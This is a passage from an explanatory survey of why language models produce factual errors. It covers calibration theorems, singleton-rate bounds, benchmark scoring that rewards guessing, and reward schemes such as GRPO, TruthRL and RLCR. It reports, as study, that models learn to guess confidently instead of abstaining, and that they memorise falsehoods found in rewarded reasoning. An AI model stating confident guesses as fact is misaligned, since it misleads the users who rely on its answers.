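| Guesses evenly over 365 dates | 0.500 | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 0.501 | 1 | none | 100% |
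| Always says "I don't know" | 0.500 | 1 | none | 0% |
| Knows the date | 0 | 0 | none | 0% |

A model that lacks the fact can avoid errors only by being badly calibrated. The abstaining model is badly calibrated because it always produces a text that never appears in this corpus. But bad calibration doesn't by itself prevent errors, since the model that always gives the same wrong date has the same $\delta$ as the one that abstains.

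### Why training keeps δ small

The theorem gives a useful limit only when $\delta$ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that cross-entropy makes it small. They multiply the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a number $s$, then rescale all probabilities to total 1. At $s = 1$, the slope of the loss with respect to $s$ is $q(T) - p(T)$, so whenever $\delta$ is not zero, a small change in $s$ would lower the loss. For example, if the texts above the threshold make up 50 percent of real text but 60 percent of the model's output, multiplying their probabilities by two-thirds and rescaling brings their share down to 50 percent. This lowers the loss by about 0.02 nats per text. A network flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment will tend to make it during training.

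This argument uses the average loss over all text from $p$, whereas training lowers the loss on a sample. The two losses can diverge, as they did when Zucchet and colleagues' model became overconfident about people outside its corpus. Such overconfidence raises $\delta$ and weakens the bound, but it doesn't make the model more accurate.

The best-known evidence on calibration comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely after pretraining and less closely after reinforcement learning. This evidence is indirect, because choosing among four letters differs from generating a statement. A developer could estimate $\delta$ directly by sampling training texts and generated texts and comparing the share of each that lies above the threshold. A low value would be easy to achieve, because even a model that gives every plausible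 text the same probability has a $\delta$ of 0.

### Facts that appear once

The birthday example assumes that the fact is missing. Predicting a model's overall error rate also requires knowing how often facts will be missing. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) took an estimate of this frequency from an older problem in statistics.

Suppose a collector has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the collection. The collector can estimate the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species by picking any of the 100 and imagining that it was caught last. Its species would have been new if it is the only one of its kind, which is true of 20 in 100, so the estimate is 20 percent. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which goes back to Alan Turing. The probability it estimates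 is called the missing mass.

Kalai and Vempala considered facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as who ate which sandwich last Tuesday. If half of the posts of this kind in a corpus state something that appears nowhere else, then about half of future posts of this kind will also state something new. A well-calibrated model therefore gives about half of its probability to statements it has not seen, and almost all of those are false. The formal result assumes that the corpus contains only truths, that plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths, and that the unseen statements are all about equally likely to be true.

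Kalai and colleagues later derived the same kind of bound from their classification theorem and extended it to cover prompts and abstention. In their setting, each question has one correct answer, which chance picks evenly from the possible answers and independently of every other question. The corpus sometimes answers a question and sometimes abstains. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the corpus answers exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples, $N$. With a probability of at least 99 percent, whatever the learning algorithm,

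$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, and the 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and an abstention. The third term allows for chance variation in the sample. If the singleton rate is 0.2, each question has 364 wrong answers, $N$ is 100 million and $\delta$ is 0, the bound is $0.2 - 0.0055 - 0.0146$, or about 0.18. With a million examples it drops to 0.08, and with 100,000 it falls below zero.

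Kalai and colleagues also describe a perfectly calibrated algorithm that nearly reaches this limit. It memorises every answer in the corpus. When the corpus has no answer to a question, it abstains as often as people do and otherwise guesses evenly among the possible answers. In the earlier case with 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most 0.201. So a calibrated model must make roughly this many errors, but it need not make more.

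People often summarise the theorem by saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, the model will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This summary can obscure two details. First, the singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. A corpus that gives Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times and two other people's once each has a singleton rate of 20 percent, although half of its people are singletons. Second, the errors need not concern the singletons. The algorithm in the proof gets those right because it has memorised them. It errs only on people whose birthdays the corpus never gives, and the proof uses the singletons only to estimate how often such people will come up.

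If the corpus has no information about a question, the trained model can't depend on the answer, so the proof can treat the answer as chosen at random after training. Any rule for accepting and rejecting answers then has an average error rate of one half on that question. The classifier's error is therefore at least half the missing mass, and the factor of 2 in the classification theorem raises this bound to the full missing mass.

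Abstentions in the corpus lower the bound without eliminating it, since they add to $N$ but not to the number of singletons. The theorem also assumes that questions have the same relative frequencies in use as in the corpus. Kalai and colleagues expect still more errors when these frequencies differ. A model whose corpus contains many abstentions may instead decline to answer more often, as the largest SYNTH model did on unfamiliar subjects.

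The singleton rate is a simple count. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that a developer could therefore use it before training to estimate a model's error rate for a given kind of fact, provided the model turns out to be well calibrated.

### Experiments with rare facts

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) report what they call the first experimental test of this relationship. They took true entries from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They copied each entry a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, so a few entries had very many copies and most had few. They changed the shape of this distribution to vary the share of facts that appeared once. They then drew 10,000 examples for each corpus and trained a bigram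 model, which chooses each item based only on the one before it.

As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false statements in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent. An error rate below the share of facts seen once doesn't contradict the theorem, because the models also became less calibrated as that share rose. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied a good deal with the model and the data, so they claim only that the quantities move together.

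The trend may have other causes. With 10,000 examples in every corpus, a corpus made up entirely of singletons contains 10,000 distinct facts, while one with no singletons contains at most 5,000, so the models that made few errors also had fewer facts to learn. A bigram model can also combine parts of different facts. If two films share a director, it can start with one film and finish with the genre and year of the other. Miao and Kearns found that models that used more context made fewer errors, which suggests that some of the bigram models' errors came from their short context and not from missing facts.

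In the more surprising experiment, Miao and Kearns deliberately made the models less calibrated by counting some training examples an extra time while keeping the singleton rate fixed. Doing this for 312 examples, about 6 percent of the corpus, halved the rate of false statements in some cases, and the effect was largest when the singleton rate was high. When they counted every example an extra time, the effect disappeared because doubling all the counts leaves the probabilities unchanged.

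The researchers also tested the idea on transformers that they fine-tuned on 10,000 synthetic biographies. In T5-small, a small model from 2019, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40 percent. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas it kept improving slowly in the model trained without repetition. The same late repetition increased false statements in two versions of GPT-2, which, like today's chatbots, predicts each token from the ones before it. In these models, repetition at the start of training reduced false statements by 8 to 10 percent.

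These results fit the theory in that a less calibrated model can make fewer errors. They are weaker evidence for repetition as a remedy, because they measure the share of generated statements that are false, and a model can lower that share by restating facts it has seen many times. Miao and Kearns list this bias among the main limitations of their work. The two theorists, Kalai and Vempala, were the reviewers of the published article.

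### Errors without calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model cannot avoid errors just by giving up calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements outside its training data. A model that never innovates only repeats its corpus, so it never errs, because the framework assumes the corpus is true. A model that innovates at all will almost certainly give some probability to falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated.

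Let $K$ be the largest possible number of true statements and $|U|$ the number of unseen statements. The model cannot distinguish unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, so any unseen statement it generates is true with probability at most $K/|U|$. If this ratio is 1 in 1,000, then with at least 95 percent probability, at least 98 percent of the model's innovation falls on false statements.

This removes the calibration condition and one of Kalai and Vempala's two assumptions about how evenly probability is spread over unseen statements. But when Das and Srivastava restate their result in terms of missing mass, the bound shrinks by a factor of $K + 1$. With a million true statements and a missing mass of 20 percent, the minimum error rate guaranteed for a calibrated model would be at most 0.00002 percent. So the result is informative about models whose innovation rate is known, but it provides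 little information about how often a model must err when only its corpus is known.

The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that unseen truths look just like unseen falsehoods. This is reasonable for birthdays and sandwiches but false for sums, because a model that has learned addition can produce a correct answer that no one has written down. Das and Srivastava trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked people and language models whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed closely followed the innovation rate. But a text can be a good review and still be untrue, so this experiment measures coherence, not factual accuracy. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on a model's output might reduce its errors without stopping it from innovating, and a verifier is one source of such feedback.

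### How far the bound reaches

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues attribute errors to fitting the distribution of text, and next-token training is one way to do this. Their proof does not refer to tokens, so the same bound would apply to a model that produced whole paragraphs in one step, if developers trained it to match $p$. They therefore reject the idea that errors arise because the model generates "Adam Kalai was born on" before it has a date to complete the sentence.

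The bound applies to base models, which have only been pretrained. Later training can teach a model to abstain, which raises $\delta$ so that the theorem no longer constrains the model. Kalai and colleagues separately attribute the errors that remain after post-training to scoring that rewards guesses.

Text generators are known to invent references to books and articles, and the singleton rate doesn't explain why. Publications usually appear many times in a large corpus, in places such as authors' web pages, CVs and other works' bibliographies, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the network may lack the capacity to store them all, and note that looking references up in a database would help, even if the database were built from the same corpus.

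The classification theorem can still cover such cases, because a classifier may fail for reasons other than missing facts. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. It can't determine whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence. If both sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. More recently, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as a few tokens, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out first and counted correctly. Other causes of error include computationally intractable questions, questions unlike anything in the training text, and falsehoods in that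 text.

Another limitation is that the test's wrong answers are random. Suppose a model has learned only that Moss was born in autumn and guesses evenly among 91 dates. Its classifier accepts those 91 dates and rejects the others, which make up three-quarters of the wrong dates in the test, so it gets only 12 percent of the test wrong. With $\delta$ at 0, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 24 percent, but the model's actual error rate is 99 percent. Models often narrow the answer down to a few plausible candidates, and the bound can then be true but far too low to be useful.

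A separate verifier with no information beyond the generator's corpus can't catch errors about arbitrary facts by recognising the right answer. The theorem's proof covers every rule for accepting and rejecting answers, so this verifier would also fail half the test on an unseen birthday. It could still stop the system from stating false birthdays by rejecting every date, provided the system abstained each time.

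### Claims that errors are inevitable

Some papers claim more broadly that factual errors are inevitable in all language models. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define truth as a computable function that gives the right output for every input, and a hallucination as any disagreement with it. They show that no language model can learn every computable function, so a model used as a general problem solver will sometimes be wrong. Proofs of this kind usually go through a list of all possible models and construct a truth function that disagrees with each one on at least one input.

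*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version: there is a single assignment of acceptable answers to questions for which every language model errs on infinitely many questions, regardless of its architecture or training data. But an infinite set of questions may hardly ever come up. There are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, for example, and nobody asks them. With enough good training data, the probability of an error can be made very small even though infinitely many questions would cause one, which is what "statistically negligible" means in the title.

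Abstention also counts as a failure in both results. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" differs from the true answer, just as a false answer does. In the stronger theorem, a program that always abstains is one of the models that must err, so "I don't know" must be unacceptable for infinitely many questions. The proofs show that no program can answer every question correctly, but not that a program must state falsehoods when it lacks an answer.

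Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats the parts of a network as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and each trying to influence the answer. He proves that when the parts compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining them can satisfy four conditions at once: truthful reporting, no confidence beyond what the parts supply, participation by every relevant part, and the best answer that the knowledge allows. In the versions closest to real networks, the combined answer has a measurable excess of confidence, though it may well be true. The size of the excess depends on how one divides the network into parts. Karpowicz says that this does not prove that every model or every query must fail, so his result is much weaker than his title suggests.

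In reply to claims that errors are inevitable, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never makes them. It answers using a calculator and a database of questions with correct answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The program is a sound counterexample, but it avoids errors by declining nearly every question people might ask. Kalai and Vempala had already warned readers not to take their own theorem as proof that errors are inevitable.

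Separate theoretical work examines what a model loses by avoiding errors in this way. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that an algorithm that sees only valid strings from an unknown language can eventually produce new strings that are all valid, even though it can't identify the language. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas later found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or fail to cover the full range of valid ones.

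## How later training and scoring reward guessing

The lower bound on errors applies only to models that have just finished pretraining, so it doesn't explain why chatbots still invent answers after post-training. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this to how tests are scored. Most tests give a wrong answer and an abstention the same score, so a developer who picks the model with the best score will tend to pick one that guesses.

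Two small OpenAI models from 2025 illustrate the problem. The table gives their results on SimpleQA, first with the plain question and then with an added instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

| Model | Question | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | plain | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | plain | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | with instruction | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
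| GPT-5-mini | with instruction | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini almost never declined to answer, and it overtook o4-mini in accuracy. Kalai and colleagues had published slightly different figures for plain questions in 2025, but they show the same pattern, with error rates of 75 percent for o4-mini and 26 percent for GPT-5-mini.

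The two models seem to have learned about equally many answers. One instruction raised GPT-5-mini's error rate from 21 to 77 percent, so missing knowledge alone can't explain how often a chatbot states falsehoods. The error rate also depends on what the model does when it lacks the answer, and post-training can change that.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none. A model with no information about Ada Moss would still earn 1/365 of a point on average by naming a date.

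Kalai and colleagues prove this for any beliefs the test-taker may have, even uncalibrated or unreasonable ones. They assume a finite list of possible answers, at least one of which is correct and isn't an abstention. The probabilities that each answer is correct then add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above zero, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

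This result matters only if such tests are common. The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points for being unhelpful, while a fair reply containing factual errors can get 5 or 6. Another of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration doesn't measure factual errors, since a model that answered every question wrongly with 0 percent confidence would get a perfect score.

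Kalai and colleagues argue that evaluations contribute to errors indirectly. They say developers choose data, architectures and training methods by their effect on test scores, so a technique that gives up some accuracy for far fewer errors appears to make a model worse. The survey shows that this incentive exists, but not how often it has led a developer to turn down such a technique.

### Putting a price on errors

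Suppose a test takes away $L$ points for a wrong answer and still gives 1 for a right one and 0 for an abstention. Guessing then pays on average only if

$$p - L(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a model should answer when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90 percent. Giving $t$ points for an abstention and nothing for an error creates the same incentive, because answering then has a higher expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds $t$. A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a penalty of 1/364 of a point would cancel its expected gain.

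Exams with negative marking have long used this idea, and C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and refusals for pattern-recognition systems in 1970. The penalty $L$ is hard to choose because some errors, such as inventing the weight limit of a lift, could do much more harm than others, such as inventing an expansion for an acronym. A model that declines whenever it is less than 90 percent sure will score lower than one that guesses freely if the test has no penalty, but higher if the penalty is 9. The question itself doesn't show which scoring rule applies, so Kalai and colleagues propose including the rule in it.

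### Stating the rule in the question

A February 2026 test on the full set of SimpleQA questions compared plain answers from each of four models with a simple safeguard. Under the safeguard, the model answers twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The safeguard relies on the tendency of guesses to vary between attempts. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai.

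Each cell below gives the average score for plain answers, followed by the score with the safeguard.

| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
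| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The score with no penalty is accuracy, and the safeguard lowered it for all four models when the question didn't mention scoring. For Gemini 3 Pro, the first two columns imply that the share of questions answered correctly fell from 71 to 61 percent, and the share answered wrongly fell from 28 to 9 percent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, even though it removed two-thirds of this model's errors. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

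The result for stated scoring with no penalty is weaker than it looks, because the researchers used a different safeguard. Abstaining is pointless under that rule, so they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. Gemini's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 therefore comes from choosing between answers and doesn't measure the effect of abstaining. With a penalty of 1, the original safeguard helped whether or not the question stated the rule, so the experiment supports penalising errors at least as strongly as it supports announcing the penalty.

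Stating the threshold in the prompt improved the plain answers. GPT-5 scored 0.18 instead of 0.05 at a penalty of 1, and the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, the plain answers of all four models scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. The models still answered too often with the exact threshold in the prompt, which suggests that they overestimated their chances of being right, a problem that better incentives at test time can't fully correct.

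Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so questions without one are closer to ordinary use. They add that their three grades have no category for replies such as "I would guess", which tell a user more than either a bare answer or a refusal. They also caution that the table isn't a fair ranking of the models, because they ran each one with its default settings and didn't equalise costs.

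### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

In the first stage of post-training, developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers with the same cross-entropy loss as before. For instance, a writer who knows Ada Moss's birthday might write an example that asks for it and answers "4 October". If the model has already learned the date, the example teaches it to answer questions of that form. If not, the easiest thing for it to learn may be to answer such questions with a confident date, whether or not it has learned the correct one.

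In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues tested how fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts affects a model's accuracy. They sorted questions by whether a pretrained model could already answer them, then fine-tuned the model on mixtures with different shares of unfamiliar facts. The model learned the unfamiliar examples more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it became more likely to answer other questions wrongly, roughly in proportion to the number of new facts it had learned. Stopping training early avoided much of this effect.

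The harm may come less from unfamiliar questions than from the answers attached to them. Kang and colleagues (2025) found that a fine-tuned model's replies to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers in its unfamiliar training examples. If those answers are "I don't know", the model learns to reply that way too. The SYNTH models, which learned to decline from examples in their pretraining text, fit this pattern. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) conclude from this line of work that developers should train a model on its own answers to improve factuality, because unfamiliar reference facts can increase errors.

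### Rewards from an answer key

Reinforcement learning can use a scoring rule directly as a training signal. For a question with a known answer, the model writes several replies, and a program scores each one by comparing its final answer with an answer key. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, each reply's effect on training depends on how far its reward is above or below the average for the same question.

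Suppose a model writes eight replies to a question about a birthday. One gives the right date by luck, four give wrong dates, and three say "I don't know". If only the right date earns a point, the average reward is 1/8. The lucky guess scores above the average, so training makes it more likely. The wrong dates and the abstentions score below it, so training makes them less likely. If no guess had been right, all eight rewards would equal the average and the model wouldn't change. Such a reward can therefore make abstaining less likely but can never directly make it more likely.

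Song and colleagues (2025) found that standard reinforcement learning could reduce the rate at which models refused unanswerable questions by more than 80 percent. When they made a tenth of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded the models for recognising them, the models regained much of their ability to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, became the best-known example of a newer model with more errors. The Day After AI's blog post *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* puts its error rate at around 33 percent on PersonQA, an OpenAI test about public figures, and notes that o4-mini's was higher. OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini gave 16 percent for the older o1. But o3 also got more questions right than o1, 59 percent against 47, as one would expect of a model that attempts more of them. OpenAI said it needed more research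 to find the cause. The models differed in more than their rewards, so the comparison can't show whether the rewards caused the higher error rate.

### False statements in rewarded reasoning

Scoring against an answer key also covers only the final answer, not the long chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before it. A model asked for the world's highest mountain may write that Everest is in Arizona, take it back, and then answer "Mount Everest". The answer is correct, so training makes the whole text more likely, including the sentence about Arizona.

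Atmakuru and Goyal measured whether models retain such statements. They used GRPO to train six open Qwen and Olmo models on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge, and QuALITY, which has questions about articles and stories. Before the QuALITY training, they taught the models those articles and stories through further pretraining. They picked out false statements from replies with correct final answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the statement as one option. They then compared how often the model chose that option before and after the training step that had rewarded the statement.

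After training, the models chose the rewarded falsehoods 4.83 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 0.17 points for false statements that the models had produced on held-out questions, which were not used in training. Whether a model had retracted a statement in the same chain of thought made little difference to the increase, at most 0.18 points in any model. The effect lasted through a second pass over the training questions. A common penalty for drifting from the original model reduced the effect by only about half a point.

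The increase was generally larger for harder questions, and the way GRPO weights replies may explain why. The method usually divides the difference between each reply's reward and the average reward by the standard deviation of the rewards. If one reply in eight is correct, it gets a weight of about 2.6. If seven in eight are correct, each gets about 0.4. A false statement in a rare correct reply is therefore reinforced much more strongly than one in a common correct reply. This weighting is useful in mathematics, where a rare correct reply may contain a method worth learning. It is less useful for simple recall questions, which involve no such method.

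In a further test, Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one of the wrong options with "none of the above". After training had rewarded the falsehood, the share of questions on which the models chose this option fell by an average of 7.23 points. Because "none of the above" was the correct choice, the test doesn't show that a model would prefer the falsehood to a stated true answer. Atmakuru and Goyal point out that picking an option doesn't mean the model would volunteer the statement in an ordinary answer, though they found that the models gave the falsehoods a higher probability as free text. Although the models memorised falsehoods as a side effect, the same training improved their accuracy on new questions, by about 3 percent on TriviaQA and 9 percent on QuALITY over two passes.

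Flawed reasoning that reaches a right final answer is a different problem from guessing. A penalty for wrong final answers wouldn't remove it, because the final answer is right. That would require checking the reasoning itself, for example with a verifier that judges each claim.

### Rewards for abstention and honest confidence

A reward can include the same penalties as a test. *TruthRL*, a 2025 method, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. This is the scoring rule with $L = 1$, so the model gains by answering when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. For the eight replies about a birthday, the average reward drops to −3/8. The three abstentions now score above average, so training makes them more likely. Across four benchmarks, *TruthRL* reported 28.9 percent fewer factual errors than with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards.

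The method fixes one threshold for every user. Damani and colleagues (2025) leave the threshold open in a method called RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model gives an answer along with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. It earns 1 point if the answer is right, minus the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with full confidence thus earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

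$$p - \left[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\,\right]$$

The average reward is largest at $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. That maximum is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Damani and colleagues reported an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.37 after ordinary right-or-wrong training and 0.03 after RLCR, with about the same accuracy. A model trained with RLCR will still name a date for Ada Moss, but it should attach a confidence of about 0.3 percent. The user, or the software around the model, then has to decide how to act on that confidence. This avoids choosing $L$ in advance, but it doesn't protect users who ignore the confidence.

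Both methods use an answer key, so they apply most easily to questions with short, known answers. They also reward a model for estimating how likely its answer is to be correct, which it may do well on the training questions but badly on others.

### Error rates in 2026

Newer tests produce very different estimates of how common factual errors are, largely because they count different things. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) starts conversations from 950 questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model has to cite sources for its factual claims. A judge model then looks up the sources, reading the full text where it can. A claim counts as an error if the cited source can't be found or doesn't support it, so some true statements with bad citations will be counted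 as errors.

For the first three subjects, the error rate is the share of checkable claims that fail, based on up to five claims sampled from each reply. For programming, it is the share of replies that contain at least one invented package, import or function call. The overall rate averages all four subjects, so it mixes per-claim and per-reply rates. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest overall rate of the 17 configurations tested, at 30.2 percent, compared with 60.0 percent without search. GPT-5.2 with reasoning had a rate of 38.2 percent with search and 53.8 percent without.

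Search mostly helped with finding real sources. On research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference from 28.1 to 6.4 percent, but 51.6 percent still contained something the source didn't support, down from 73.8 percent. The judge also adds uncertainty. Its decisions about support matched those of human annotators 87.9 percent of the time, compared with 92.5 percent between two humans, and the check covered only ten replies.

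Fan and colleagues deliberately chose obscure subjects for HalluHard, and GPT-5 had an error rate of 71.8 percent on it. On LongFact, which also checks single claims but covers well-documented topics, the GPT-5 models had an error rate of around 1 percent without web search. Neither figure is a general error rate for the model.

In a smaller experiment, the same researchers asked models short questions about real but little-known artworks and papers, and about invented ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure paper leaves enough trace in the training data to give a guess a chance of being right, whereas an invented one leaves none. The scoring argument would predict this pattern, although a wholly unfamiliar name may simply be easier for a model to recognise.

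AA-Omniscience, the test by Jackson and colleagues, has short-answer questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In October 2026, a different model led on each of the three measures in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version from Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 68 percent of all questions correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among responses that weren't correct, at 4 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is again 1.

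These measures can be converted into one another. Fable's net score was 46, so it must have answered about 22 percent of all questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it didn't get right. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11 percent, which together with its net score implies about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. Fable ranks higher if there is no penalty for errors, and Carbon ranks higher once the penalty is more than about half a point per error. Argon's hallucination rate was 4 percent, but it isn't among the top three for net score, which implies that it got fewer than half of the questions right.

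| Test and subject | Counted as errors | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluHard, legal cases | claims that the cited source doesn't support | sampled checkable claims | 33% (Claude Opus 4.5 with search) |
| HalluHard, programming | replies with invented code elements | all replies | 29% (Claude Opus 4.5 with search) |
| AA-Omniscience, all fields | wrong answers | responses that weren't correct | 11% (Gemini 4 Carbon), about 69% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
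| AA-Omniscience, all fields | wrong answers | all questions | about 5% (Gemini 4 Carbon), about 22% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

When AA-Omniscience came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best had 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best score has quickly risen to 54. Easier questions can't explain the rise, because the revised version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to few wrong answers, and OpenAI's and xAI's standing mainly to accuracy. Less than a year later, an Anthropic model led on accuracy, but it gave wrong answers to most of the questions it didn't get right instead of declining to answer.

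Some errors in everyday use have causes other than guessing. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The answers to many questions were reliable, but some chatbots presented outdated figures as current, or gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. If a model doesn't detect that its information is out of date, even a heavy penalty for wrong answers won't lead it to abstain.

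At least one widely watched ranking has begun to credit abstention. Version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's general index of model ability combines nine tests, including AA-Omniscience. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, AA-Omniscience makes up 15 percent of the index, with 10 percent for accuracy and 5 percent for avoiding wrong answers when the model doesn't have the right one. If a model gets half the questions right and abstains on the rest, one more guess raises its expected score only if the guess is more than 50 percent likely to be right, the same threshold as with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer.

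## How verifiers are trained to score text

Developers can penalize a generator for wrong answers during training only where an answer key exists. A verifier learns from labelled texts and then scores new ones, so it can judge texts that have no key. Developers train verifiers with several losses, and what a score means depends on the loss used.

### One text, one label

A verifier usually starts as a pretrained language model. Developers add a scoring head, a small final layer that turns the network's internal representation of a question and an answer into one number, $s$. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, converts $s$ into a score $r$ between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The usual loss, as Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Generative Verifiers*, is binary cross-entropy:

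$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[c_i\log r_i + (1-c_i)\log(1-r_i)\big]$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so only one of the two terms counts for each answer. With a score of 0.9, a correct answer has a loss of 0.11 nats and a wrong one has a loss of 2.30. Training raises $s$ for a correct answer in proportion to $1-r$, and lowers it for a wrong answer in proportion to $r$. Answers that the verifier scored confidently and wrongly therefore cause the largest changes.

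The training loss for a verifier includes a term for wrong answers, which next-token training lacks. When a generator trains on "Ada Moss was born on 4 October", the probability of that date rises, and the other 364 dates lose probability only because the total must stay at 1. A verifier scores each date separately, and its scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so it can give all 365 dates a low score or several of them a high one.

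Suppose the training data pair each name once with the right date and once with a wrong one. A verifier that has learned nothing about Moss minimizes its expected loss by scoring every date at 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats. The uninformed generator had a loss of 5.90 nats on the date, and sampling from it produced a false statement. A score of 0.5 doesn't help the user judge the date, but it isn't a false statement, and the software can treat it as a reason to abstain. Training the verifier this way requires someone to supply the wrong dates and label them as wrong.

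### Two answers compared

Many verifiers learn from pairs of answers, one better than the other. The Bradley–Terry loss, named after a statistical model from 1952, uses only the difference between their scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(s(y^+) - s(y^-)\big)$$

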